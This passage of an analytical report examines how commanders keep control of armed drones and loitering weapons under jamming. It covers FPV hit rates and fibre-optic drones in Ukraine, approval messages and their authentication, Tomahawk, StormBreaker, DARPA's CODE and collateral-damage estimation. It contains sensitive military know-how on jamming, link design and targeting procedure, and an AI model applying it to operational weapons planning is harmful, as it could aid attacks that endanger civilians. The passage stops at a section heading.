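Remote control takes a lot of people. The three to six people that CSIS counted for one small strike drone in Ukraine cannot easily share their attention among several attacks. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use an idea they call neglect tolerance to explain why. It describes how well a robot keeps working while its operator attends to something else. If a robot needs the operator for a time IT and can then manage alone for a time NT, one person can handle at most

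NT / IT + 1

robots of the same kind. A robot that needs 10 seconds of attention and then works alone for 40 allows one person to run five. An FPV drone on its final approach has an NT close to zero, so its pilot can fly one. A large drone that circles on autopilot has a longer NT, but only until its crew begins to study a target. The formula also assumes that the robots take turns to need attention, and two farmhouses may need it at the same moment.

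The other drawback of remote control is that it depends on the link, so a jammer that breaks the link usually stops the steering, the search and the attack at once. A fast link is also easier to jam than a slow one, for the reasons given in the previous section. Remote control therefore gives the commander the best view of the farmhouse when the enemy is jamming the link least.

### Hit rates and jamming in Ukraine

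The war in Ukraine has produced by far the most experience with piloted drones, but neither army publishes hit rates that outsiders can check. Watling and Reynolds (2025) write in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operators' skill. Jakub Jajcay, a former member of an FPV team in Ukraine, reported in *War on the Rocks* the same year that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target.

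Defenders report much lower success for the attacker. In the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Vadym Pliasov on Digitalization and Technology at Radio NV* (2025), Pliasov, an electronic-warfare officer, said that his unit's sector faced up to 400 Russian FPV attacks a day and that 90 to 95% did not reach their targets. On a day with 400 attacks, 20 to 40 drones would still reach their targets.

Pliasov credited a centre that combines jamming with air defence, drones and intelligence. Two weeks earlier, the same corps, the 7th Air Assault Corps, had said in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that electronic warfare alone suppressed up to 95% of enemy drones. That can hardly be true of all drones, because jamming has no effect on those controlled through a cable. It could have stopped 95% of Russian drones only if no more than one in 20 used a cable. The figure may describe radio-controlled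 drones on the best days.

Defenders have reason to praise their own defences, and they may count as stopped drones that failed because of a flat battery or a pilot's mistake. Attackers know better how many drones they launched, but they may mistake a near miss for a hit. A success rate between 5 and 45% fits all these claims, but that range is too wide for fine comparisons. None of the figures reliably separates drones lost to jamming from those lost to guns, nets, weather and faults. They do suggest that most FPV drone attacks fail, even though a human guides the drones.

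### The spread of fibre-optic control

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both avoid jamming by controlling drones through an optical fibre, which unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies and gives the pilot a sharp picture until impact. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026), Russia first used such drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia there, which the Atlantic Council partly attributes to the drones. However, the Ukrainians depended on a single supply road, which would have made them vulnerable to any weapon that could reach it.

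Ukraine then caught up. Babel's *Ukraine is catching up with Russia in the use of fiber-optic cables* reported that in June 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, admitted that Russia was ahead in the number and range of these drones. A month later Ihor Raikov, who led the drone unit of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, estimated that fibre-optic drones flew "probably" half of the missions that ordinary FPV drones would otherwise fly, according to NV's *Ukraine’s drone mastery overwhelms Russia’s numerical superiority* (2025). Deliveries also grew quickly. According to the trade site GSMinfo's *Дрони на оптоволокні*, contracts of the State Logistics Operator, a military purchasing agency, accounted for 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025. By April 2026 that year's deliveries had already passed 92% of that number, or about 344,000.

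The steepest reported rise comes from Ukraine's National Guard. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth. The figure covers one force, which fights on particular parts of the front, and measures drones used rather than targets hit.

Other figures from the Guard suggest that its attacks became more effective in the same period, though they don't establish that cable was the reason. Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половина вражених дронами ворожих цілей знищується* (2026) quotes the Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, as saying that its drone crews hit a target every six minutes on average in 2025 and destroyed one every 22. In 2026 they hit one every three minutes and destroyed one every five, so the share of hits that destroyed the target rose from about 27% to 60%. Heavier charges, better crews, softer targets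 or a change in reporting could all have contributed. The number of crews also grew by 66%, and the figures don't include the number of flights, which is needed to calculate a hit rate.

Russian practice seems to vary by sector. In May 2026 Serhii Lavrentiev, a drone operator in the Kharkiv region, said that 90% of the drones in Russian attacks in his area used fibre, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast in 2026* (2026). That month an Azov brigade officer near Dobropillia, call sign Rishala, told 24 Канал (*Не на оптоволокні*) that the Russians there still used radio more often than fibre. He added that his side usually recognises a fibre-optic drone only from its wreck or its trail of cable, which makes any count uncertain.

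### The drawbacks of cable

The spool is heavy. GSMinfo describes a 1.4 kg spool that holds 15 km of fibre. At the same weight per kilometre, 50 km would weigh about 4.7 kg and 100 km more than 9 kg. The Moscow Times (2025) reports canisters of up to 5 kg, which force makers to reduce the explosive charge. The canister also makes the drone easier to see, and an engineer told the newspaper that someone with a good shotgun can easily shoot it down. These drones are also harder to manoeuvre, and Rishala says they fly lower and more slowly than radio-controlled ones.

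The fibre can also snag, kink or break, and a break ends control at once. Illia Filimonov of the Ukrainian manufacturer 3DTech says in РБК-Україна's *П'ять БПЛА на оптоволокні з одного пульту* (2026) that the causes include sharp turns, obstacles, vehicles that run over the fibre, and other drones that cross it. His company sells a station that connects up to five drones to one console. This saves equipment, but people still have to watch the five video streams. The crew can also split the drones among three consoles.

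A drone with a 15 km spool has a range of less than 15 km, because turns and detours use up fibre. Rishala said shorter range was one reason the Russians keep using radio. But spools are getting longer. Lavrentiev said that Russian drones had gone from 20 or 30 km of fibre in 2025 to 50 km in 2026. In November 2026 Safronov reported that a Chinese firm was offering reels of up to 100 km in Russia (*Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, 2026), though the offer doesn't prove that a drone can carry such a reel into battle. Later that month Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russia was using more fibre-optic Molniya drones, which fly at a height of about 50 metres (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

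Soldiers and researchers disagree about whether cable protects the pilot. News Sniffer's *‘They cannot be jammed’*, an archived news report from 2025, mentions operators who traced cables back towards the place of launch. But in 24 Канал's *Не только РЭБ* (2026), the Ukrainian commander Dmytro Filatov says that crews of radio-controlled drones need high ground, where they are easier to find, while a cable works from almost anywhere. The pilot can sit farther back if the cable runs to a station near the front and a satellite link connects the pilot to that station. 3DTech is preparing to test this with Starlink. This reintroduces a radio link, but the receiver at the front is on the ground, farther from enemy jammers than the drone is.

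In the running case, a cable would give the commander good video despite the jamming, if the farmhouse is within reach and she already knows roughly where to look.

### Sending only the important parts of the picture

Where cable can't reach, the remaining way to keep live control is to send less video data. Romaniak and Levus (2026), in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*, tried this in a simulation of supply robots. Their software picks out important parts of the image, such as obstacles, and prioritizes them over the background. It also stores commands on the robot to bridge short gaps in the link, and switches between manual, shared and autonomous driving as the link quality changes. They compared it with a system that always sends full frames at a constant rate.

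On a degraded channel with a two-second delay and a capacity of 1 Mbit/s, average video demand fell by 95%, from 8.0 to 0.4 Mbit/s, and the rating for the usefulness of the picture rose from 1.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. In a separate scenario with interruptions and jamming-like losses, the share of lost or expired commands fell from 45% to 8%, and the time to restore control fell from between three and five seconds to less than one. Romaniak and Levus credit the improvements in the second scenario to the stored commands and the switch to autonomy, so those improvements are not evidence that cropping the picture helps.

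The researchers also compared their system with a weak baseline. The older system sent 8 Mbit/s over a channel that could carry only 1 Mbit/s, and any encoder that adapted to the channel would have done better. The simulator left out the bursts of loss that real jamming causes, and the researchers did not test each part of their system separately. They report that the robot carried out commands after 0.8 seconds on average, which is hard to explain because the channel's delay was two seconds. Storing commands can smooth a robot's movements but can't make a new command arrive sooner.

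The saving in data is the result that applies best to weapons. By the arithmetic of the previous section, video at 0.4 Mbit/s withstands ten times as much jamming as video at 4 Mbit/s. The jammer that broke up the full video from 63 km away would have to come within 20 km to break up the smaller video. But the smaller video still needs eight times the data rate of the 50 kbit/s link and 400 times that of the slowest one, so it allows remote control under moderate jamming but not under heavier jamming.

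Stored commands are less suitable for weapons than for supply robots. A supply robot can safely follow a slightly old instruction to drive on, and it can stop if no more arrive. An old order to attack is dangerous, because a child may have entered the target area since the commander gave it. Such an order should expire within seconds, even if that means more commands are lost. An order to break off an attack should stay valid however late it arrives.

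Cropping the picture also has a drawback that the supply robots did not face. Software that looks for air-defence vehicles would keep the vehicle sharp and treat the farmhouse as background, although the signs of civilians are in and around the house. The designer could have the software send doors, windows and yards in full too, but cropping would then save less data. The commander could also ask for a sharp picture of any part of the scene, but she would first have to suspect that something was there.

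## Control by short messages

In a short-message exchange, the commander's control depends on how much information the aircraft's message contains and how old that information is by the time she answers.

### The exchange step by step

The aircraft searches the sector on autopilot while its software checks the camera's images for air-defence vehicles. When a match passes a set threshold, the software starts to track the object. The aircraft doesn't have to report at once. It can circle the farmhouse again, which uses fuel and time but no data, and it can descend out of radio contact to photograph the yard, then climb again to transmit.

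The software then composes a request, and the radio sends it repeatedly until an answer arrives or the request expires. Every copy has the same number, so headquarters can discard duplicates. If the vehicle moves or somebody walks into the yard, the aircraft sends a replacement request with a new number.

The commander can answer "yes", "no" or "more". "Yes" permits one attack on one vehicle. "No" forbids it, and can include an order to keep watching or to move on. The commander uses "more" to request specific information, such as a picture of the yard from the north or a report when the vehicle drives off.

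Before acting on an approval, the aircraft checks that it came from the commander, is still valid and concerns the vehicle now in view. If any check fails, the aircraft discards the approval and waits as long as its standing orders allow.

Once the commander has sent a yes, she can withdraw it only if her cancellation gets through the jamming before the aircraft fires. For that short time she is on the loop, although the exchange is meant to keep her in it. The sooner a yes expires, the shorter this period is.

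### What a useful message contains

The table shows one way to fill a 300-byte request. The sizes are illustrative.

| Field | Content | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Number of the aircraft and of the request | 8 |
| Target | Type, confidence, next most likely type | 6 |
| Position | Coordinates, margin of error, speed and course | 14 |
| Time | When the camera last saw the vehicle | 6 |
| Collateral damage estimate | Low, middle and high figures, with the main assumptions | 40 |
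| Surroundings | Nearby buildings, people and cars; which sides of the house the camera has seen | 50 |
| Expiry | When the request lapses | 4 |
| Aircraft | Fuel and weapons left | 6 |
| Authentication | A code that shows who sent the message | 16 |
| Error correction | Extra bits that let the receiver repair damage | 150 |

Four bytes each for latitude and longitude are enough to mark a point to within about a centimetre. The aircraft can't measure a position nearly that precisely, so the margin of error is worth sending too. If that margin is larger than the distance between the vehicle and the farmhouse, the coordinates alone don't show which of the two a missile would hit.

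A confidence figure can easily mislead. Suppose the sector contains five air-defence vehicles and 500 lorries, and the software flags 90% of the air-defence vehicles and 2% of the lorries. It will flag four or five air-defence vehicles and about ten lorries, so only about 31% of its requests will concern a real target. A commander who reads "90%" may well take it as the chance that the flagged vehicle is a real target. The software should send the actual chance instead, although it can only calculate this from a guess about how many lorries are in the sector.

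The collateral damage estimate needs a range for a similar reason. An average of one casualty could mean that the attack is expected to harm a single farmer, or that there is a one-in-five chance that a family of five is at home. The commander might decide differently in the two cases, and a single number would not distinguish them.

The designer also has to choose what to leave out. Ted Maciuba, a US Army robotics official, told Breaking Defense that Army robots would send a burst of "militarily interesting" findings instead of full-motion video, with small pictures tied to places on a map. Software uses these to build a synthetic view for the soldiers. Such a filter may remove signs of civilians, as software that crops live video may.

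The surroundings field therefore has to distinguish a yard where the camera detected nobody from a yard the camera never covered. Otherwise, both could appear as "people: 0".

### How long the exchange takes

A 300-byte request contains 2,400 bits, and a 12-kilobyte image contains 96,000. The table also includes the 200-bit answer from the earlier calculation and an assumed half minute for the commander to decide.

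| Step | 50 kbit/s | 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.05 s | 2.4 s |
| Image | 1.9 s | 96 s |
| Commander reads and decides | 30 s | 30 s |
| Answer | 0.004 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 32 s | 129 s |

Without the image, the exchange takes about 30 seconds on the faster link and 33 on the slower one. The data rate hardly matters because the commander spends nearly all of that time thinking. With the image, the exchange takes more than two minutes on the slower link, long enough for a vehicle at 50 km/h to travel 1.8 km.

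The image is small as well as slow to arrive. At one bit per pixel, a plausible rate for a compressed photograph, 12 kilobytes hold 96,000 pixels, enough for a 320 by 300 picture. If the picture covers 64 by 60 metres, each pixel is 20 cm wide. The commander could see a car in the yard, but a person seen from above would be only two or three pixels across. Cropping the picture to 16 by 15 metres around the front door would shrink each pixel to 5 cm, but she would no longer see the rest of the yard.

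On the slower link, it makes sense to send the request first, then a thumbnail, which is a tenth the size of the full image and takes just under ten seconds to send. The full image follows only if the operator asks for it. But she has to wait longer to be more certain, which encourages her to decide on the text alone.

### Repeats, and why jamming defeats them

Some transmissions will fail. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, and no result affects the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is

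1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When *p* is 0.3, five tries deliver the request 83% of the time. If the answer also gets five tries, the full exchange succeeds about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83). Ten tries each way raise this to 94%, but the ten requests take 24 seconds to transmit at 1 kbit/s.

Asking for more information requires a second exchange. Even if the extra information fits into another short message, the chance that both exchanges succeed is only 48% with five tries for each message.

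A picture is much less likely to arrive intact. The 12-kilobyte image fills 40 packets of 300 bytes each. If the aircraft sends each packet five times, the chance that all 40 arrive is less than one in a thousand. Some codes let a receiver rebuild the picture from almost any 40 or so packets. With such a code, the aircraft would have to send about 133 packets on average, which takes six seconds at 50 kbit/s and more than five minutes at 1 kbit/s.

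Messages to the aircraft usually get through less often than messages from it, because its receiver is usually closer to the jammer. Suppose a request from the aircraft gets through half the time and an answer from headquarters only a tenth of the time. If each is sent five times, the exchange succeeds 40% of the time. But the answer is only a twelfth as long as the request, so headquarters can send it 60 times in the time that five requests take, which raises the success rate to 97%.

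All these figures are too optimistic because they are calculated as if each attempt were independent. A jammer that blocked the first message is usually still transmitting when the second is sent a few seconds later, and a ridge that blocked the first is still there. In an extreme case, a jammer blocks everything 70% of the time, in stretches of several minutes, and nothing the rest of the time. Each transmission still succeeds with probability 0.3, but five quick attempts nearly always succeed or fail together, so the chance of delivery stays close to 30% instead of rising to 83%.

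Spreading out the attempts helps if the gaps between them are longer than the jamming lasts. But if the attempts are several minutes apart, the vehicle may be gone before the last one. Between attempts, the aircraft can also change, for example, its frequency, its height or the side of the ridge it flies on. An enemy who listens for each burst and jams in response can still defeat many of these changes, so the true success rate depends partly on the enemy's behavior, which a designer can't calculate in advance.

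### Checking that the answer is genuine and current

The aircraft and headquarters share a secret key, a long random number that a technician loads before take-off. A computer at headquarters combines the key with the contents of the answer to produce a short code, then sends the answer and the code to the aircraft. The aircraft repeats the calculation and compares its result with the code it received. If an enemy has invented the answer or changed a single bit of a real one, the two codes will almost certainly differ. With a 128-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

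The authentication code does not stop an enemy from recording a real yes and transmitting it again an hour later, when the aircraft is watching a different vehicle. The answer therefore includes the request number, and the aircraft accepts each number only once. The whole answer fits into 200 bits: 128 for the code, 16 for the aircraft, 24 for the request number, 8 for the decision and 24 for its expiry.

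The request number also ties the commander's decision to what she read. Suppose request 41 predicts no more than one casualty, and she approves it. Meanwhile a car turns into the yard, and the aircraft sends request 42 with a higher estimate. Her approval of request 41 then arrives. It is genuine and only seconds old, but the aircraft should reject it because she gave it for a different scene. If every small change produced a new request, no answer would ever be valid, so someone has to decide beforehand which changes require one, such as a person within 50 metres or a vehicle that has moved more than ten.

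It is harder to decide when an approval should expire than under remote control, where an order to attack can lapse within seconds because the commander sees a nearly live picture. In the exchange above, the picture is at least half a minute old when the commander's answer arrives. A person walking at normal speed covers more than 40 metres in that time, which may be enough to get from the farmhouse door to the vehicle. An approval that lapses ten seconds after she sends it would still be based on the older picture. It is therefore safer to set the time limit from when the camera took the picture. The aircraft can do this with its own timer, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the one at headquarters.

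A tight limit protects civilians, but on a slow link many good answers will arrive too late to use. A designer can relax the limit somewhat if the aircraft compares the scene with its request once more just before firing. This final check is valuable, but no human takes part in it, and it can catch only changes that the software can recognise.

### Weapons that already take orders in flight

Armed forces have been sending short orders to weapons in flight for more than two decades. The version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that the US Navy introduced in 2004 has a two-way satellite link. According to the Naval Air Systems Command's web page *Tomahawk* (NAVAIR, 2025), operators can switch the missile over the link to any of 15 stored targets or to new coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area and send back pictures of damage, and the latest version can still receive new targets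 in flight. The US military news report *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet* (DVIDS) adds that the missile sends messages about its own condition and accuracy.

A 2015 test closely resembled the exchange over the farmhouse. According to the missile's maker, Raytheon (2015), a Tomahawk launched from a destroyer took a photograph, sent it to fleet headquarters by satellite, and circled while it awaited instructions. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* reports that staff in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on an island off California, which it hit. The staff were directing several missiles at once, but the others were computer simulations. The test shows that a weapon can send a picture and wait for an order, but not that it can find a target and describe it, because the photograph was for assessing damage and people chose the new target.

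The US Navy and Air Force also developed a common set of messages for different weapons. According to NAVAIR, the aim was to update a target's location after launch, switch to another target or abort the attack. Engineers demonstrated the technology in 2005 and circulated a first formal draft in 2008. The messages travel over Link 16, a tactical data network that NATO forces share. A NAVAIR briefing lists two kinds of message, directives to the weapon and status responses from it. In more than 140 runs over 12 demonstration missions, test weapons confirmed the information they held, reported their status and signalled hits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NATO later approved a single standard for such messages, according to infolotnicze.pl's *Changes in Link-16 mean new possibilities for weapons control*.

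StormBreaker, a 250-pound glide bomb, has an encrypted link of this kind. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, a report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says the aircraft's unit or a controller on the ground can use the link to update the target, choose another or abort. But a glide bomb has no engine, so it can't circle while a commander decides. To stop it, she must get an abort order to it before it lands, which is control by exception. The Tomahawk, by contrast, can circle until an answer arrives or its fuel runs out.

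StormBreaker's secure link also contributed to delays in mission planning and testing. Inside Defense reports that planning took testers an average of more than 50 minutes per bomb, against a limit of five minutes, partly because loading Link 16 data was cumbersome. According to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*, trouble delivering cryptographic information was one of several causes of delay that limited the programme to one test mission on the F-35 and three on the F/A-18 in fiscal year 2023. A year later DOT&E noted significant progress with the cryptography, but other problems had pushed the expected service dates back to fiscal 2025 for the F/A-18 and 2026 for the F-35. DOT&E reports that the bomb had already entered service on the F-15E in September 2022.

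A weapon may receive a message and still fail to act on it. Trimble, in *SDB Teaming Demo Makes Link, But Bad Software Spoils Plan*, describes a test of Golden Horde, a US Air Force project on bombs that cooperate. Two bombs exchanged data and worked out a new plan, but they could not use the plan because technicians had loaded the wrong software. In the final test of that phase, six bombs linked up with one another and with a ground station, then turned to a new high-priority target, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

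### DARPA's CODE programme

In these examples, people chose the targets. The Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment programme (CODE), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, gave the aircraft more initiative. DARPA's *CODE* describes a plan in which a team of unmanned aircraft assesses its own situation and sends recommendations to a single supervisor, who approves or disapproves them.

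The 50 kbit/s link in the running case comes from CODE's specifications. Paul Scharre, author of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, told Atherton that such a link back to the commander could in principle carry a snapshot of a military object "maybe every other second". In two seconds, the link carries 12.5 kilobytes, almost exactly the size of the image in the running case. Atherton thinks such low-resolution pictures may be good enough to keep track of what the drones are doing, which is much easier than judging whether anyone is at home.

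The commander could circle a few aircraft on her screen and tell them to search an area, and the software would divide the work among them. According to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), rules set before the mission determined whether the system then carried out the new plan directly or waited for her approval.

DARPA tested CODE over three weeks in Arizona in 2018, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A commander gave the aircraft their objectives, and they searched for and engaged targets behind simulated air defences while communications and GPS were unavailable. When the link failed, they continued "without live human direction" (DARPA, *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands*, 2018).

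In the final demonstration of CODE in February 2019, DARPA flew six real Tigershark drones with up to 14 simulated aircraft in four runs against virtual targets and threats (DARPA, 2019). Previously, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. CODE let the aircraft share information and adapt as new targets and threats appeared.

DARPA calls both tests successful, but its releases don't report the hit rate, the number of wrong identifications or lost messages, or how long the commander took to answer. They don't make clear whether she approved each attack or only the objectives, and they mention no civilians, real or simulated. The Tigersharks also had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. A slower aircraft covers less ground while it waits for an answer, so delays may have caused fewer problems in the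 tests than they would in service.

The tests mainly examined how the aircraft would operate without the commander. They provide good evidence that a team can keep flying and searching through a blackout, but little evidence about whether a commander can make sound decisions over a 50 kbit/s link.

### Experiments with one supervisor and several vehicles

In his MIT master's thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) measured how delay affects a team of unmanned vehicles supervised by one operator. In his simulation, four self-steering vehicles searched for ten moving targets in ten-minute missions. The operator identified each target they found, approved their task list, and had to confirm every weapon launch.

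Southern varied the delay on each link from 0 to 10 seconds, the pattern of links between the vehicles and the ground station, and how often the software prompted the operator to review the plan. He ran each of the 126 combinations 30 times, for 3,780 missions in all. Since no volunteer could complete that many, he replaced the operator with a program based on the behaviour of 30 people in an earlier experiment.

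Delay barely affected the search. The share of targets found fell by two to four percentage points as soon as there was any delay, then stayed level as the delay grew. The share of hostile targets destroyed kept falling, by 15 to 17 points at the longest delay, a large drop given that the average over all missions was 25%. The difference makes sense because a vehicle can search without instructions, while an attack needs a chain of messages, and a delay on the link holds up every step. The vehicle reports a target, the operator identifies it and approves the task, the vehicles settle which of them will carry it out, and the armed vehicle asks for permission to fire.

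The pattern of links mattered too. In one version, Southern removed eight of the 20 one-way links but left every vehicle in direct contact with the ground station, and the team destroyed about as many targets as before. In another, each vehicle or station could send only to the next one in a ring, so at the longest delay a message could take 40 seconds to arrive. The team then destroyed 19.5% of the targets, compared with 28% when fully connected. This suggests that a designer with little capacity to spare should protect the links to the human first, although Southern did not test the importance of individual links.

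Prompting the operator to review the plan more often did not make up for the delays, and it reduced accuracy in handling text messages. In the earlier experiment, people received text messages telling them which unidentified targets were hostile or friendly. Southern's program, set to match their accuracy, acted correctly on 70% of these messages when prompts came at least 45 seconds apart, but on only 40% when they came every 30 seconds. A commander who answers requests from many aircraft could run into the same problem.

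The experiment tested delay but not lost messages, and it assumed that people behave the same way on a bad link as on a good one. Southern recommended checking this assumption with real operators. It may not hold, because *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which missions went worse when the human lacked information about the robots.

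Confirming a launch took four seconds on average. But the operator only had to find the target on a map and press a button, and in Southern's program the answer was always yes. Nobody had to read a collateral damage estimate or consider whether to refuse, so the decision about the farmhouse would probably take much longer than four seconds, and it may take longer than the half-minute in the running case.

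## How a machine estimates collateral damage

The aircraft's request to the commander must include a figure for the expected harm. Military analysts already produce such figures, and software for the aircraft would probably start from their method. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all US forces, sets out the US version. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that the instruction's successor is classified, so some details may have changed.

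### The procedure for human analysts

The instruction lists five questions to answer before an attack. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still achieve the attack's purpose? If not, how many casualties is the attack likely to cause? Finally, would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

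To see who the weapon could harm, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target or the aim point. Its radius is the reach of the warhead plus an allowance for error in where the weapon lands and where the target is. For example, nine out of ten missiles might land within 5 metres of the aim point, and nine out of ten target coordinates might be accurate to within 12 metres. The combined error is the square root of 5² + 12², or 13 metres. If the warhead is dangerous out to 47 metres, the hazard radius is 47 + 13, or 60 metres.

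The analyst then works through up to five levels.

| Level | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anything of concern lies within one large radius that covers almost any conventional US weapon |
| 2 | The same, with a radius for precision-guided weapons in general |
| 3 | The same, with the radius of one particular warhead |
| 4 | The same, for a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target, near a given type of building |
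| 5 | How many civilian casualties to expect |

If the hazard area is clear, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where the radius is usually smaller but the attacker has less freedom in choosing and using the weapon. In the first three levels, a clear result means a person standing in the open outside the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

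In the running case, the farmhouse is 40 metres from the vehicle, well inside the 60-metre radius. Level 4 rarely helps against a vehicle, because the warhead would normally have to bury itself in the ground before it exploded. That leaves level 5, which uses this formula for each building:

casualties = (floor area affected / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, how close the people are and whether they are indoors. Suppose the farmhouse has two floors of 1,000 square feet (93 square metres) each. A regional table lists one person per 1,000 square feet in such houses by day and three at night. The house is in the outer half of the hazard area, where the factor for people indoors is 0.25. The estimate is therefore 0.5 casualties by day and 1.5 at night, which the analyst rounds up to 1 and 2.

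Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst compares the estimate with a cutoff from the rules of engagement. With a cutoff of 1, the commander could approve an attack on the vehicle by day but not at night. If the estimate is above the cutoff at all hours, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it. The US military removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that without a cutoff, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much harm is acceptable.

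The estimate is meant to inform the commander's judgment, not replace it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it one input among many, and the French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its own method as an aid to decision-making rather than a restrictive framework.

When time is short, aircrew or a forward observer can make a quicker "field" estimate, typically by voice and without level 4. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk. The aircraft over the farmhouse has about as little time, but its software could still use the full tables.

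### What the software could do on board

Software already does much of the calculation. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) named two approved programs. By 2019 the US armed forces required a newer one, DCiDE, according to a US Air Force document quoted by Defense Daily. But US Central Command told Defense Daily that the methodology is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that such tools need direct input from trained analysts. People still confirm what the target is, outline the buildings and judge what each is used for.

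An aircraft that searches by itself would have to do more of this work. *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem*, by Henry, a US Army captain, points out that the methodology was designed for stationary targets that analysts can find on satellite images, and works poorly for moving ones. Henry proposes using AI to update the estimate in real time. The table shows how an aircraft and its headquarters could divide the work.

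| Step | On board the aircraft | From headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the hazard area | Locate the vehicle and look up the warhead's radius | Radius tables |
| Find buildings and people | Detect and measure them with the camera | Lists and outlines of protected sites |
| Estimate how many people are indoors | Count arrivals and departures | Population tables, earlier surveillance |
| Calculate the casualties | Multiply and add | Nothing further |
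| Predict later effects | Recognise a pylon or a fuel tank, perhaps | Maps of power and water networks, models of floods and toxic clouds |

Technicians could load most of the headquarters data before take-off, but it goes out of date. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed, but a family can return to a farmhouse in an afternoon. If doctors open a clinic in the barn, headquarters could send the clinic's coordinates to the weapon in a few bytes, though jamming might block even that.

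Software is well suited to comparing many ways of making the same attack. Most of a warhead's fragments fly forward, so a missile flying away from the farmhouse is less dangerous to the occupants than one flying towards it. Moving the aim point to the far end of the vehicle may also help. The aircraft could calculate the expected harm for each option and send the commander the best one.

The calculation is harder for a moving target. If the vehicle drives off at 50 km/h, it covers about 210 metres during a 15-second missile flight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts draw hazard areas around the houses along the road instead of around the vehicle. They estimate low collateral damage if they are reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside all of these areas when the missile explodes. The aircraft could repeat this check several times a second.

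### A simple model of the farmhouse

The US formula is a rough version of a more general sum over all the places where the attack might harm someone:

expected harm = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

Here *n* is the number of people expected at a place and *p* is the chance that the attack harms each of them. In the US formula, the floor area and the population table give *n*, and the casualty factor stands in for *p*.

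Suppose there is a 50% chance that a family of four is at home, and the house is otherwise empty. The expected number of occupants is two. If each occupant has a 20% chance of being harmed, the expected harm is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 casualties. The chance of at least one casualty, if one person's harm does not affect another's, is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.30

The estimate of 0.4 casualties is the average for an empty house, where the attack harms nobody, and a full one, where the expected harm is 0.8 casualties and the chance of at least one is 59%. The commander would therefore gain more from finding out whether anyone is at home than from a better blast calculation.

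The average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. The calculation treats each person's risk as independent, which may be right for fragments, since they might hit one person and miss the next. But if the main danger is that the house collapses, the family will probably either all be harmed or all escape harm.

| Casualties | Each person harmed independently | House collapses or protects everyone |
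|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected number | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An attack that could make the house collapse is less likely to harm anyone, but far more likely to harm the whole family. Suppose the aircraft reports as its "high" figure the number that casualties should exceed in no more than one in 20 such attacks. That figure is two in the first case and four in the second. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts never to present the level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count, and require them to tell the commander the assumptions and uncertainties behind their mitigation measures.

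### Where the physics ends

Zając notes that even authors who are sceptical of autonomous weapons do not question that a machine can make a basic estimate. He calls this step "physics, not ethics". That description fits much of *p*, since engineers can test how far a warhead throws its fragments and how much blast a brick wall withstands.

The US methodology leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as those of fuel or stored ammunition, because nobody can predict them consistently. An air-defence vehicle carries fuel and missiles. If there is a 30% chance that they explode too, and an explosion would raise each occupant's chance of harm from 20% to 60%, the overall chance becomes 32% and the expected harm rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

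Physics has much less to offer on *n*, the number of people present.

### People the camera does not see

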